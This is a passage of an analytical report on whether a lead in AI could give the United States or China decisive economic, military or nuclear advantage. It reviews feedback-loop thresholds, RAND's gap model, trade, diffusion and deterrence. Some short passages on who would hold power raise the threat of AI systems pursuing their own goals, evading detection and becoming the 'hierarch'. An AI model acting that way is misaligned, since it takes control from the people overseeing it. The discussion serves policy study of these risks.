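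A rise of half is not enough. Research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled every year, so it has taken about a doubling of effort to get a doubling of efficiency. The loop sustains itself only if a doubling of efficiency also doubles research productivity. In symbols, the condition is

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is about 1, because effort and efficiency have grown at the same rate. The last term is about 6.5, the number of points gained when efficiency rises 2.7-fold. For progress to speed up without more people and chips, the research gain per point therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. At 9 per cent the product is 0.585, so progress would slow down if developers stopped adding them.

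A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress as long as developers keep adding resources. If the three terms stayed constant, software would eventually improve about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.585), or 2.4, times as fast as it would without help from AI. A country with more chips and better models would benefit more, even without explosive growth.

The 9 per cent is rough because it rests on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos Preview put the figure at roughly four times. Anthropic also says that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code may not bring proportionally more discoveries, and Anthropic benefits commercially when people believe its models are this useful.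 Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

The threshold is uncertain too. It is based on the assumption that software efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates cited for that assumption is tenfold. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But research effort may now be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The published data are not enough to tell for certain whether the laboratories have passed the threshold.

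Even a loop that passes the threshold could run into a bottleneck. Laboratories already use most of their research compute for experiments, and AI systems that write code ten times faster would still have to wait for chips to test it. Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only some parts of the process. If training a model took two steps of equal cost and AI made one of them free, the total cost would fall by half, then stop falling until AI could improve the other step.

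AI might also excel at only a narrow set of tasks. Progress is likely to be fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and making models run more cheaply. Those fields could speed up while robotics, manufacturing and weapons testing continue at their old pace, so a country might lead in improving software and gain much less power than Good's argument implies. Governments or the laboratories could also deliberately slow the process.

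### RAND's model of a widening gap

A country's AI progress can accelerate without widening its lead, because the follower may also accelerate or copy the results. RAND's economic model, by Tobias Sytsma, therefore tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI. The hardware gap, h, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader's level is twice as high, and 2.3 means it is ten times as high.

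Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h), with the last term applying only if z is larger than h

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which fades after a period of between three months and two years. The income gap, y, depends on the other gaps. The three λ terms are what each gap does on its own. If λx is −0.15, copying halves the technology gap in about four and a half years. If λx is positive, better AI helps to build better AI and the gap feeds itself, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. The remaining terms link the gaps to one another:

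- β is how much the leader's technology improves because more people use it, for example through data and experience.
- ρ is how much better technology increases use.
- μ is how much extra income goes into hardware.
- τ is how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use.

#### Deriving the two conditions

Suppose that the head start has faded, hardware is plentiful and there is no intelligence explosion, so λx and λz are both negative. A deployment gap z pushes the technology gap up by βz a year, while copying pulls it down by |λx|x. The two forces balance when x equals βz/|λx|. In the same way, a technology gap x supports a deployment gap of ρx/|λz|. After one trip round the loop, the original deployment gap has been multiplied by βρ/(λxλz). If that fraction is greater than 1, the gap comes back larger each time. The gap therefore widens when

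βρ > λxλz

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use more AI than its chips can run, so h replaces z in the first equation. If investment also moves quickly to wherever it earns most, the income gap y equals x + h. The equations become

change in x = λx·x + β·h

change in h = μ·x + (λh + μ)·h

A hardware gap h now supports a technology gap of βh/|λx|, which in turn supports a hardware gap of μx/|λh + μ|. The gap widens when

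βμ > λx(λh + μ)

This assumes that μ is smaller than |λh|. If μ were larger, the leader would reinvest so much that the hardware gap would widen even without better technology.

#### Two worked cases

Sytsma chose example values to represent different views of how AI might develop. The table shows two of them.

| Term | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh (how fast each gap closes on its own) | −0.15 | −0.20 |
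| β (use improves technology) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ρ (technology increases use) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| μ (income buys hardware) | 0.05 | 0.1 |

In the stable-gap case with plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which exceeds λxλz at 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the gap would widen, doubling about every five years. Because the gaps are logarithms, a doubling squares the ratio, so a leader whose AI was 1.5 times as good would pull ahead to 2.25 times. With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is below 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the gap stays bounded, but solving the two equations gives a halving time of about 32 years.

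Hardware keeps this gap stable only because Sytsma starts the two countries almost level, with a six-month head start worth roughly 30 per cent in each dimension. If hardware (h) started at the sevenfold American advantage in compute and everything else stayed the same, it would not begin to hold the leader back for about eight years, and the gap would widen until then.

In the development-flywheel case, copying closes every gap faster than in the stable-gap case, yet the lead grows whether or not hardware is scarce. With plentiful hardware, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 far exceeds 0.04. With scarce hardware, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 exceeds 0.02, and the gap doubles about every four and a half years. The two cases have different outcomes mainly because of β and ρ. If β is 0.9, a leader that uses twice as much AI improves its technology by almost 90 per cent a year relative to the follower, not counting copying.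 If β is 0.2, the figure is 15 per cent.

Sytsma acknowledges that nobody has measured β or ρ. The history of chatbots suggests that β is modest. ChatGPT has had far more users than its rivals for most of the time since 2022, yet Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken OpenAI. Companies in one country probably copy one another more easily than rival countries do, so the chatbot history is only weak evidence about a contest between the United States and China.

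### What the simulations can and cannot show

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The leader and follower diverged in about 79 per cent of the runs. In about half of all runs, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which would require its economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the other diverging runs, about 28 per cent of the total, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

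A longer head start made outcomes more extreme but hardly changed how often the gap diverged. When investment moved quickly, 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start reached the 100-fold gap, compared with 62 per cent with a two-year head start. About a fifth of runs converged in both groups. If the model is right, a six-month American lead could matter as much as a lead of one or two years, because the strength of the feedback would decide the outcome.

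These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means 62.5 per cent of the runs assumed from the start that AI progress feeds itself. Those runs always diverge in his model, and they account for 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps. Only two of the 4,000 runs reached a 100-fold gap through the flywheel of use and learning alone, and 80 did so mainly by reinvesting income in hardware.

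Roughly 2,500 runs assumed an intelligence explosion, and 78 per cent of them reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the other 1,500 or so. Readers can reweight these results by how likely they think an explosion is. If its chance is 10 per cent, the chance of a 100-fold gap is about 13 per cent, and if it is 50 per cent, about 42 per cent. These figures still depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the other parameters. He drew β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1, so their average product was 0.25, while λxλz could be at most 0.108. With plentiful hardware, most runs were therefore bound to diverge.

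His upper limit for λx also rests on a loose calculation. He takes an estimate that AI software improves about fourfold a year and supposes that automated research makes this four times faster. He assumes that half of the software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying, which gives 0.53. But 0.53 is a fixed yearly increase in the gap, whereas λx is multiplied by the gap to give the yearly increase. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, a λx of 0.5 makes the gap grow faster than his assumptions imply, which exaggerates the extreme outcomes.

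#### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested two policy packages that the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. In full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new infrastructure. In ecosystem containment, the follower uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the percentage of 100-fold gaps that each package prevented within 20 years.

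| Response | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Denial works well against a lead that grows through profits and hardware, because it breaks that feedback loop in several places. It does little against an intelligence explosion, though starting earlier helps. When the follower acted well before the leader was five times as rich, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes even with an explosion.

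The policies did poorly at preventing an explosion largely because of how Sytsma set them up. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. If λx is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, this turns it negative in 12 per cent of cases, almost exactly the share of extreme outcomes that strong denial prevented. A follower that found a better way to slow the leader's research, or stole its best model, could do much better than the table suggests.

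The results also assume that the follower can carry out these policies. But the United States, which leads in compute, is the country restricting chip exports. To carry out such policies, China would need comparable control over supplies the United States depends on.

The model leaves out alliances and most trade. It assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, that AI stays under its owners' control, and that copying does not get easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if copying did get easier, some of the runaway gaps would settle at a very large but finite size. He does not claim that a leader with a decisive economic advantage could force others to obey it.

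### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

To dominate the world economically, a country would have to pull ahead of all others combined, not just its nearest rival. Doing so would be a way for it to gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as speculative, explores how this could happen.

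Davidson's argument depends on how growth changes once AI and robots can do all the work. Economies now grow at roughly constant rates, so a country eight times as rich as another stays eight times as rich if both grow at the same rate. If machines can do the work, a country can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output, and its growth rate rises. In his simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. Suppose country A's economy starts 1.5 times as large as country B's and they don't trade. By the time A has grown tenfold, B has grown only 2.5-fold, and A is six times as large. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth by much.

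Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow together as one economy. If the other countries traded with one another, their three-quarters of world output would let them outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than that, and Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share on its own by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The comparison is generous, since Britain started from a much smaller share and much of its rise reflected an industrial lead that lasted decades.

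No country makes everything it needs, and Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output by two-thirds. He doesn't think this would stop a leader determined to dominate. If economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon recover the loss. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

Davidson takes the spread of technology much more seriously as an objection. Suppose an American company builds superintelligent AI. The quickest way to make money from it might be to sell its advice to factories in Germany, which already have the workers and machines. Those factories would then build the first advanced robots, the robots would build more robots, and much of the new industry would grow up outside the United States. Competing American companies would want to make these sales even if the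 government opposed them. Davidson therefore thinks a country could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He can imagine a small group making that effort after seizing power in a coup, or the United States and its allies making it against authoritarian countries by extending today's chip controls. He is unsure whether it would work.

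A commenter replying to Davidson on the discussion site LessWrong, under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI did the research. No human employees would know the important details, so none could leak them, and no human spy could join an all-AI team. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or possibly months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good answer to the problem of spies, but it does not deal with Davidson's German factories, because there the leader would spread its technology through its own sales.

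Davidson also considers resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled energy in space could have vastly more energy than everyone else. He thinks this is more likely to make an existing lead permanent than to create one, because a country with 60 per cent of world output might claim only 60 per cent of the new resources. The argument assumes technology far beyond anything available in 2026.

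### Why copying may keep leads short

Leads have tended to stay short because AI has improved in many small steps, and followers have taken the same steps soon after. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses this to argue that governments should not give up safety rules for speed, since any advantage would disappear within months. He points out that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Percentage gaps like these are a poor measure of ability, but the lag of four to eight months is better evidence for his argument.

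RAND cites a 2019 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, argued that a decisive advantage could emerge without any sudden jump in progress. If progress simply sped up, each month of delay would put the follower further behind. A laboratory that needs three months to train its copy of a rival's model falls behind by about four ECI points at today's pace, and would fall behind by nearly 40 if progress were ten times faster. But the leader also has to wait for its own training runs, which is one reason to doubt that progress could speed up tenfold without far more chips or much shorter runs.

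The American lead was about as large in ECI points in May 2026 as in late 2023, even though AI came to do much more of the laboratories' programming over that period. In RAND's terms, copying seems to have narrowed the gap about as much as extra chips and better tools widened it. If AI were starting to speed up its own development mainly in American laboratories, the gap in points should begin to widen and keep widening.

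A growing lead might show up late in public scores, because a laboratory that wanted to stay ahead could keep its best model for its own research and sell only weaker ones. That would also leave its rivals less to copy.

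## Does a lead in AI become military and political power?

A lead in AI becomes power only when companies, officials and soldiers use the technology, which takes years in most fields. Hacking is the main exception. The American lead over China is four to eight months, so outside hacking, a country that adopts AI a little faster could gain more than one that invents it a little sooner. There is no good evidence that China adopts it faster overall. Any power that comes from a lead might go to a company, a small group of people or the AI systems themselves instead of the state.

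Electric motors show the difference between having a technology and gaining from it. Nineteenth-century factories ran all their machines from one steam engine, through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a single electric motor saved very little energy. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) attributes the large gains to factories later giving each machine its own motor.

### Inventing a technology or spreading it

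Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, even if another country invented it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has many different uses and makes other technologies more valuable. Screws don't qualify because, although almost every industry uses them, their only use is to fasten things.

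Ding's best case is the rise of the United States after 1870. Germany had the more impressive new industry, since by 1914 its companies made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. American firms were better at spreading machine tools, which cut metal parts so precisely that workers could assemble guns, sewing machines and later cars without filing each piece to fit. This took ordinary engineers in thousands of workshops, and American colleges, many supported by federal land grants, trained them. Common standards also helped. In 1864 the Philadelphia toolmaker William Sellers proposed a standard screw thread, so that one workshop's nut would fit another's bolt. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American output per person was 23 per cent below Britain's in 1870 and 8 per cent above it in 1913, when Germany's was still 26 per cent below Britain's.

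These figures fit the theory but don't prove it, because America also had abundant land, mass immigration and a huge domestic market. Ding claims less than some of his readers do. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said his book examines how technology could have contributed to Britain's earlier rise and does not try to explain everything behind it.

Economic strength does not automatically become military strength either. In 1914 the United States had the world's largest economy but fewer than 100,000 regular soldiers. In the Second World War it converted its factories to make tanks and aircraft, and Allied output of both was more than 3.5 times that of the Axis, according to Foreign Affairs (2023).

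Other scholars think a country's rise depends on its strength in leading sectors. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, writes that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A country that makes what nobody else can make earns unusually high profits, which pay for further inventions and for armed forces. Britain's cotton mills are the usual example.

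American AI companies earn about ten times as much from AI as their Chinese rivals, which is consistent with the leading-sector view. But a lead of a few months in models is far from a near-monopoly, and Nvidia's position in chips is closer to one. Ding's theory also has a weak point when applied to AI, because the technologies he studied spread only as people learned to use them. If AI systems could reorganise a business or redesign a factory themselves, adoption might take months, and the inventor's head start would matter much more.

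Ding and Dafoe found that armed forces also adopt general-purpose technologies slowly. Engineers had a practical electric dynamo in 1871, yet armed forces were still finding new uses for electricity between the world wars, including radio, submarine engines and aiming guns. Russia was the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat, in 1904, but it had too few electrical engineers and factories to follow up. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russia did much better with submarines, a single weapon that it could buy or build without electrifying the country, and by 1914 its submarine fleet was among the world's largest.

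Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies can leave a military gap in place if one side has a much stronger industry behind it. Some analysts had expected these technologies to narrow such gaps, because private companies sell them to everyone. For AI, this conclusion doesn't clearly favour either superpower, because America has the stronger AI industry and China has more of the factories that would build AI into machines.

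### Five ways AGI could shift power

In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS describes five ways artificial general intelligence could change the balance between the United States and China. Its analysts expect all five to work in complicated ways and have limits.

**Economic growth.** RAND simulated the years from 2025 to 2045 and found that an economy that embraced AI agents could grow about 3.8 percentage points faster a year. After 20 years, it would be roughly twice as large as it would have been at the ordinary rate. The balance of power would change only if the rival did not do the same. If China got the same boost six months later, the American economy would gain only about 2 per cent relative to China's. If China got it two years later, the gain would be about 8 per cent.

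**Information.** A country whose AI systems answer most of the world's questions could influence what people believe. Anthropic argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use. But governments can block foreign services, as China does, and a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of its influence over what the model tells people, because users can alter it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors avoid.

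Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, expects AI to change warfare more fundamentally than nuclear weapons did, because armies can use it for everything from logistics to autonomous weapons, while nuclear weapons mostly deter. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to add to existing security problems and to follow the path of earlier information technologies. They disagree partly about what counts as a revolution, since an army can use AI everywhere and still have to build, test and supply its weapons at about the same speed as before.

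An AI system that pursued its own goals could weaken the country that built it and relied on it most. CNAS therefore counts failure to control AGI as something that could shift power between states.

If AI displaced workers quickly, unrest could weaken the leading country, and CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the effects. But a country can keep a technological lead despite unrest. During the Luddite riots of 1811 and 1812, Britain stationed about 12,000 soldiers in its industrial districts to stop workers smashing machines, and it still became the leading industrial power.

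### A short window to use a breakthrough

AI may soon produce breakthroughs faster than governments can use them. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, December 2026) argues that private companies and university researchers will make most of the discoveries that matter for national security, and that these will spread quickly to America's rivals. Washington's opportunity is the short period before they spread. To use it, the essay argues, the government needs a "conversion machine" of offices and procedures that can spot a breakthrough, judge its importance and turn it into a working capability before anyone else does.

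The length of the window depends on the kind of discovery. The essay mentions two cybersecurity firms that used AI to find flaws in PHP, the software behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. A government that heard first could repair its own sites and break into other countries'. Once the repair was public, any competent hacker could compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. That window might last days or weeks, long enough for an agency that already has hackers and targets to exploit the flaw.

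A new material for aircraft engines would stay useful for much longer, but the government would also take much longer to use it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2025 that major American weapons programmes were taking almost 12 years to deliver even a first usable version. Faster purchasing could shorten that considerably, but only software is likely to be ready before a lead of six months or so ends.

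The essay addresses only part of the problem, because China also has to turn discoveries into military and political power. If a breakthrough reaches both countries within six months, the one that puts it to use faster gains the advantage.

### Does China adopt AI faster?

A country that gets an AI capability six months late can catch up by adopting it a little faster. Suppose American companies take five years to put a new capability into general use. Chinese companies that got it six months later would finish at the same time if they took 10 per cent less time, or four and a half years, and would finish first if they were any faster.

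The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, claims that China is probably winning on these terms with "good enough" models. It puts the American lead in models at two to three months, shorter than most careful measurements. Chinese companies do seem to emphasise use over invention. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy, so the emphasis on adoption may be partly a response to shortages.

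The table compares the two countries on three measures. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the business figures from a McKinsey survey that Stanford's AI Index reproduced, and the figures for individuals from Microsoft.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 | IFR |
| Organisations using AI in at least one part of the business, 2024 | 82% (North America) | 75% (Greater China) | McKinsey |
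| Working-age people using AI, late 2025 | 28% | 16% | Microsoft |

China installs far more robots than the United States, but it also has more than 100 million manufacturing workers to America's 13 million, so the two countries install robots at about the same rate per worker. Most of these robots repeat programmed movements and use little modern AI. They are therefore good evidence that Chinese factories could adopt AI, but weaker evidence that the factories have already adopted it.

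However, the figures for business and personal use of AI do not show China clearly ahead, though none is reliable. McKinsey's respondents counted a company as a user even if only one department had tried AI. Microsoft has little data on the use of Chinese services and probably undercounts Chinese users, since China's official internet registry reported 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, more than a third of the population.

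Qian thinks that claims of a Chinese advantage often mistake ambitions for achievements. In August 2025, for example, the State Council set a target for AI devices and agents to reach 70 per cent use by 2027. This shows what Beijing wants, but not how many companies will put AI to good use. Ding also doubts that China has an advantage in adoption. In a 2023 article he described a "diffusion deficit", calculating that China ranked about 14th in the world on measures of innovation but only 47th on measures of how well new technology spreads. He has also noted that Chinese consumers took up mobile payments very quickly, while many Chinese businesses were slow to adopt basic tools such as cloud computing.

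China's case is strongest in open-weight models. Developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, according to The Cipher Brief. Downloads exaggerate use, because one company's computers may download the same files thousands of times. But Chinese open-weight models have also gained actual use on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose among hundreds of models. Their share there rose from about 1 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's customers care more than most about price, and large companies usually buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

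China gains less power from the popularity of its AI models abroad than one might expect from the download figures. Washington can refuse a country Nvidia's chips, and an American company can close a customer's account, but Alibaba cannot take back a model that someone has already downloaded. China benefits more slowly and less directly, as foreign programmers get used to Chinese models and some of them will rent Alibaba's cloud computers to run them.

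### How long precision weapons kept America ahead

Precision weapons gave the United States a much bigger lead than it now has in AI. American aircraft first used laser-guided bombs on a large scale in 1972, when they brought down a bridge at Thanh Hoa in North Vietnam that had survived seven years of attacks. In the Gulf War of 1991, only about 8 per cent of the bombs and missiles dropped from coalition aircraft were guided, but together with stealth aircraft and good sensors they helped cripple Iraq's air defences and command posts before a ground war that lasted 100 hours. By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the guided share was about two-thirds.

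Rivals began to respond almost at once and needed about two decades to catch up. In 1993 China's leaders told the PLA to prepare for wars under "high-technology conditions", and by 2010 it had a ballistic missile designed to hit a moving aircraft carrier. In October 2015 Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria about 1,500 kilometres away. The advantage lasted so long partly because it rested on satellites, trained crews and years of practice, which are harder to copy than a bomb, and partly because the rivals were poor. Russia's economy was collapsing in the early 1990s, and China's was about 6 per cent the size of America's in 1991, compared with almost two-thirds now.

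Precision weapons supported American primacy during those two decades. The United States could defeat almost any conventional army, but it often failed to get the political result it wanted. Kabul fell about five weeks after the bombing of Afghanistan began in 2001, and the Taliban took it back in 2021. Baghdad fell in three weeks in 2003, but American troops then fought an insurgency for years. North Korea was able to test its first nuclear weapon in 2006, even though it was within reach of American aircraft and missiles, because a war to stop it could have destroyed much of Seoul.

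Aschenbrenner expects AI to remove the delay between inventing a weapon and having enough of it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that "no godlike advances are necessary" for a decisive military advantage. If robots did all the work, the leader's economy could grow by tens of per cent a year, and its factories could turn out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But the leader would first need the robots and the factories to build them, and China starts with far more of both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who make the same point about invention in general, arguing that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

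Political influence also depends on other governments recognising the lead. People around the world watched guided bombs hit Baghdad on television in 1991, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. A government with a secret or disputed lead would struggle to win concessions without demonstrating it, and a demonstration would show rivals what to copy.

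### Who would hold the power?

An American lead in AI belongs first to a few companies. According to Segal, the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-military AI research in 2025, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. CNAS (2025) found that technical expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". Officials may therefore learn late what a new model can do. Companies also decide where to sell their products, and CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) warns that their commercial incentives will affect how AI spreads around the world.

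Companies influence the government's policy as well as the information it receives. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind China. The China researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

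The American government could take control of an AI laboratory if it were determined enough, but the law makes this slow. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who wanted to run an AI laboratory would probably need Congress's approval, or an emergency that persuaded the courts. Chinese leaders face no such obstacle. In November 2020 they halted the record share sale of Jack Ma's company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, after Ma criticised financial regulators. The Communist Party can be more confident of controlling a Chinese superintelligence project, though companies that fear the Party may hide problems from it.

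A government that controlled very powerful AI might not share that control with its own citizens. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists global tyranny by "a single unconstrained actor" among the main dangers. Seizing a country has always required many people's cooperation. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader whose soldiers, police and censors were AI systems would not have to worry about such refusals. American or Chinese dominance could then mean rule by a few dozen people over everyone else, including most of their fellow citizens.

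Rendall and his co-authors argue that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present system of independent countries with a hierarchy, but that a superintelligence its makers couldn't control "might itself become the hierarch". Either an American or a Chinese project could produce this outcome, and both countries would then lose. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) expected the danger to grow as AI systems reason better and act more independently, rather than begin at a single moment when AGI arrives. They also worried that systems pursuing the wrong goals would be hard to detect.

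Nobody knows how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. Developers can test a system, restrict what it can reach and withdraw it if it misbehaves, and a company or government that feared losing control would have good reason to take these precautions. But they take time. To turn a lead of a few months into overwhelming military power, a state would have to let AI systems design weapons, run factories and plan operations faster than people could check their work. The faster it tried to use its lead, the less sure it could be that it still controlled those systems.

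## Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

AI probably won't let one country disarm another as long as leads in AI last only months. A lead of several years would be more dangerous, especially for China, whose arsenal is about a seventh the size of Russia's. Deterrence mainly prevents conquest, so even if it survives, a country could still decline economically.

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A counterforce strike tries to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them, and to prevent retaliation it has to succeed almost completely. If an American strike destroyed every Russian silo, bomber and missile truck but missed one submarine with an average load, Russia would still have about 64 warheads, enough to hit each of the 50 largest American cities.

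### How each country protects its weapons

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate the arsenals for SIPRI in *World nuclear forces*. Their figures for January 2026 are approximate, and those for China are the least certain.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
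| Launchers for intercontinental land-based missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Submarines that carry ballistic missiles | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |

Each kind of launcher has a different weakness. A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that satellites can easily locate, but its missile can launch within minutes, before the attacker's warheads arrive. Russia and China also mount missiles on large trucks, which can leave their bases in a crisis. The trucks depend on hiding because a nearby explosion would destroy them. Submarines are the hardest to find, and the United States keeps about 970 of its 1,770 deployed warheads on them.

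China has changed its forces the most. For decades it stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and SIPRI thinks it still stores nearly all of them that way. But the Pentagon believes Chinese satellites can now detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and China, so Chinese leaders might have time to fire before it arrived, which is known as launch on warning. China has also built 320 silos for one type of missile, though SIPRI estimates that it has assigned only 150 warheads to that type. An attacker who couldn't tell which silos held armed missiles would have to hit them all.

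The American and Russian arsenals may soon grow too. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia has now, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

### The case that AI could make a disarming strike possible

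Long before modern AI, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that deterrence was weakening. In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (Foreign Affairs, 2006), they wrote that the era of mutual assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, was ending because America's arsenal was improving while Russia's decayed and China's stayed small. By "nuclear primacy" they meant the ability to disarm a rival, which is closer to a decisive strategic advantage than to ordinary primacy.

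Lieber and Press's prediction has held up poorly in one respect. China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States in 2006 and now has 475 launchers for such missiles, though not all are loaded. Russia has rebuilt its early-warning radars and satellites. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, Lieber and Press still stood by their claims 17 years later, pointing to the risk that new conventional wars would lead to nuclear threats.

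Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the argument a new basis. Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things an attacker must do:

1. Stop the defender from launching on warning.
2. Find and destroy its submarines.
3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
4. Destroy its silos.
5. Intercept any missiles that survive.
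6. Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons at all.

Pimpale thinks each of these is physically possible but has always been too expensive on the necessary scale. If AI did most of the engineering, the leading country could afford large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to look for launchers and submarines, and a much bigger missile defence. AI systems that find software flaws might also confuse or delay the defender's warning and command networks. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that this could reduce a strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order one.

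The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. Pimpale supposes that a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence loses any spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defence would win.

That example requires a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware only about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The defence would still spend more than the attacker if it had to fire several interceptors at each missile or wasted some on decoys.

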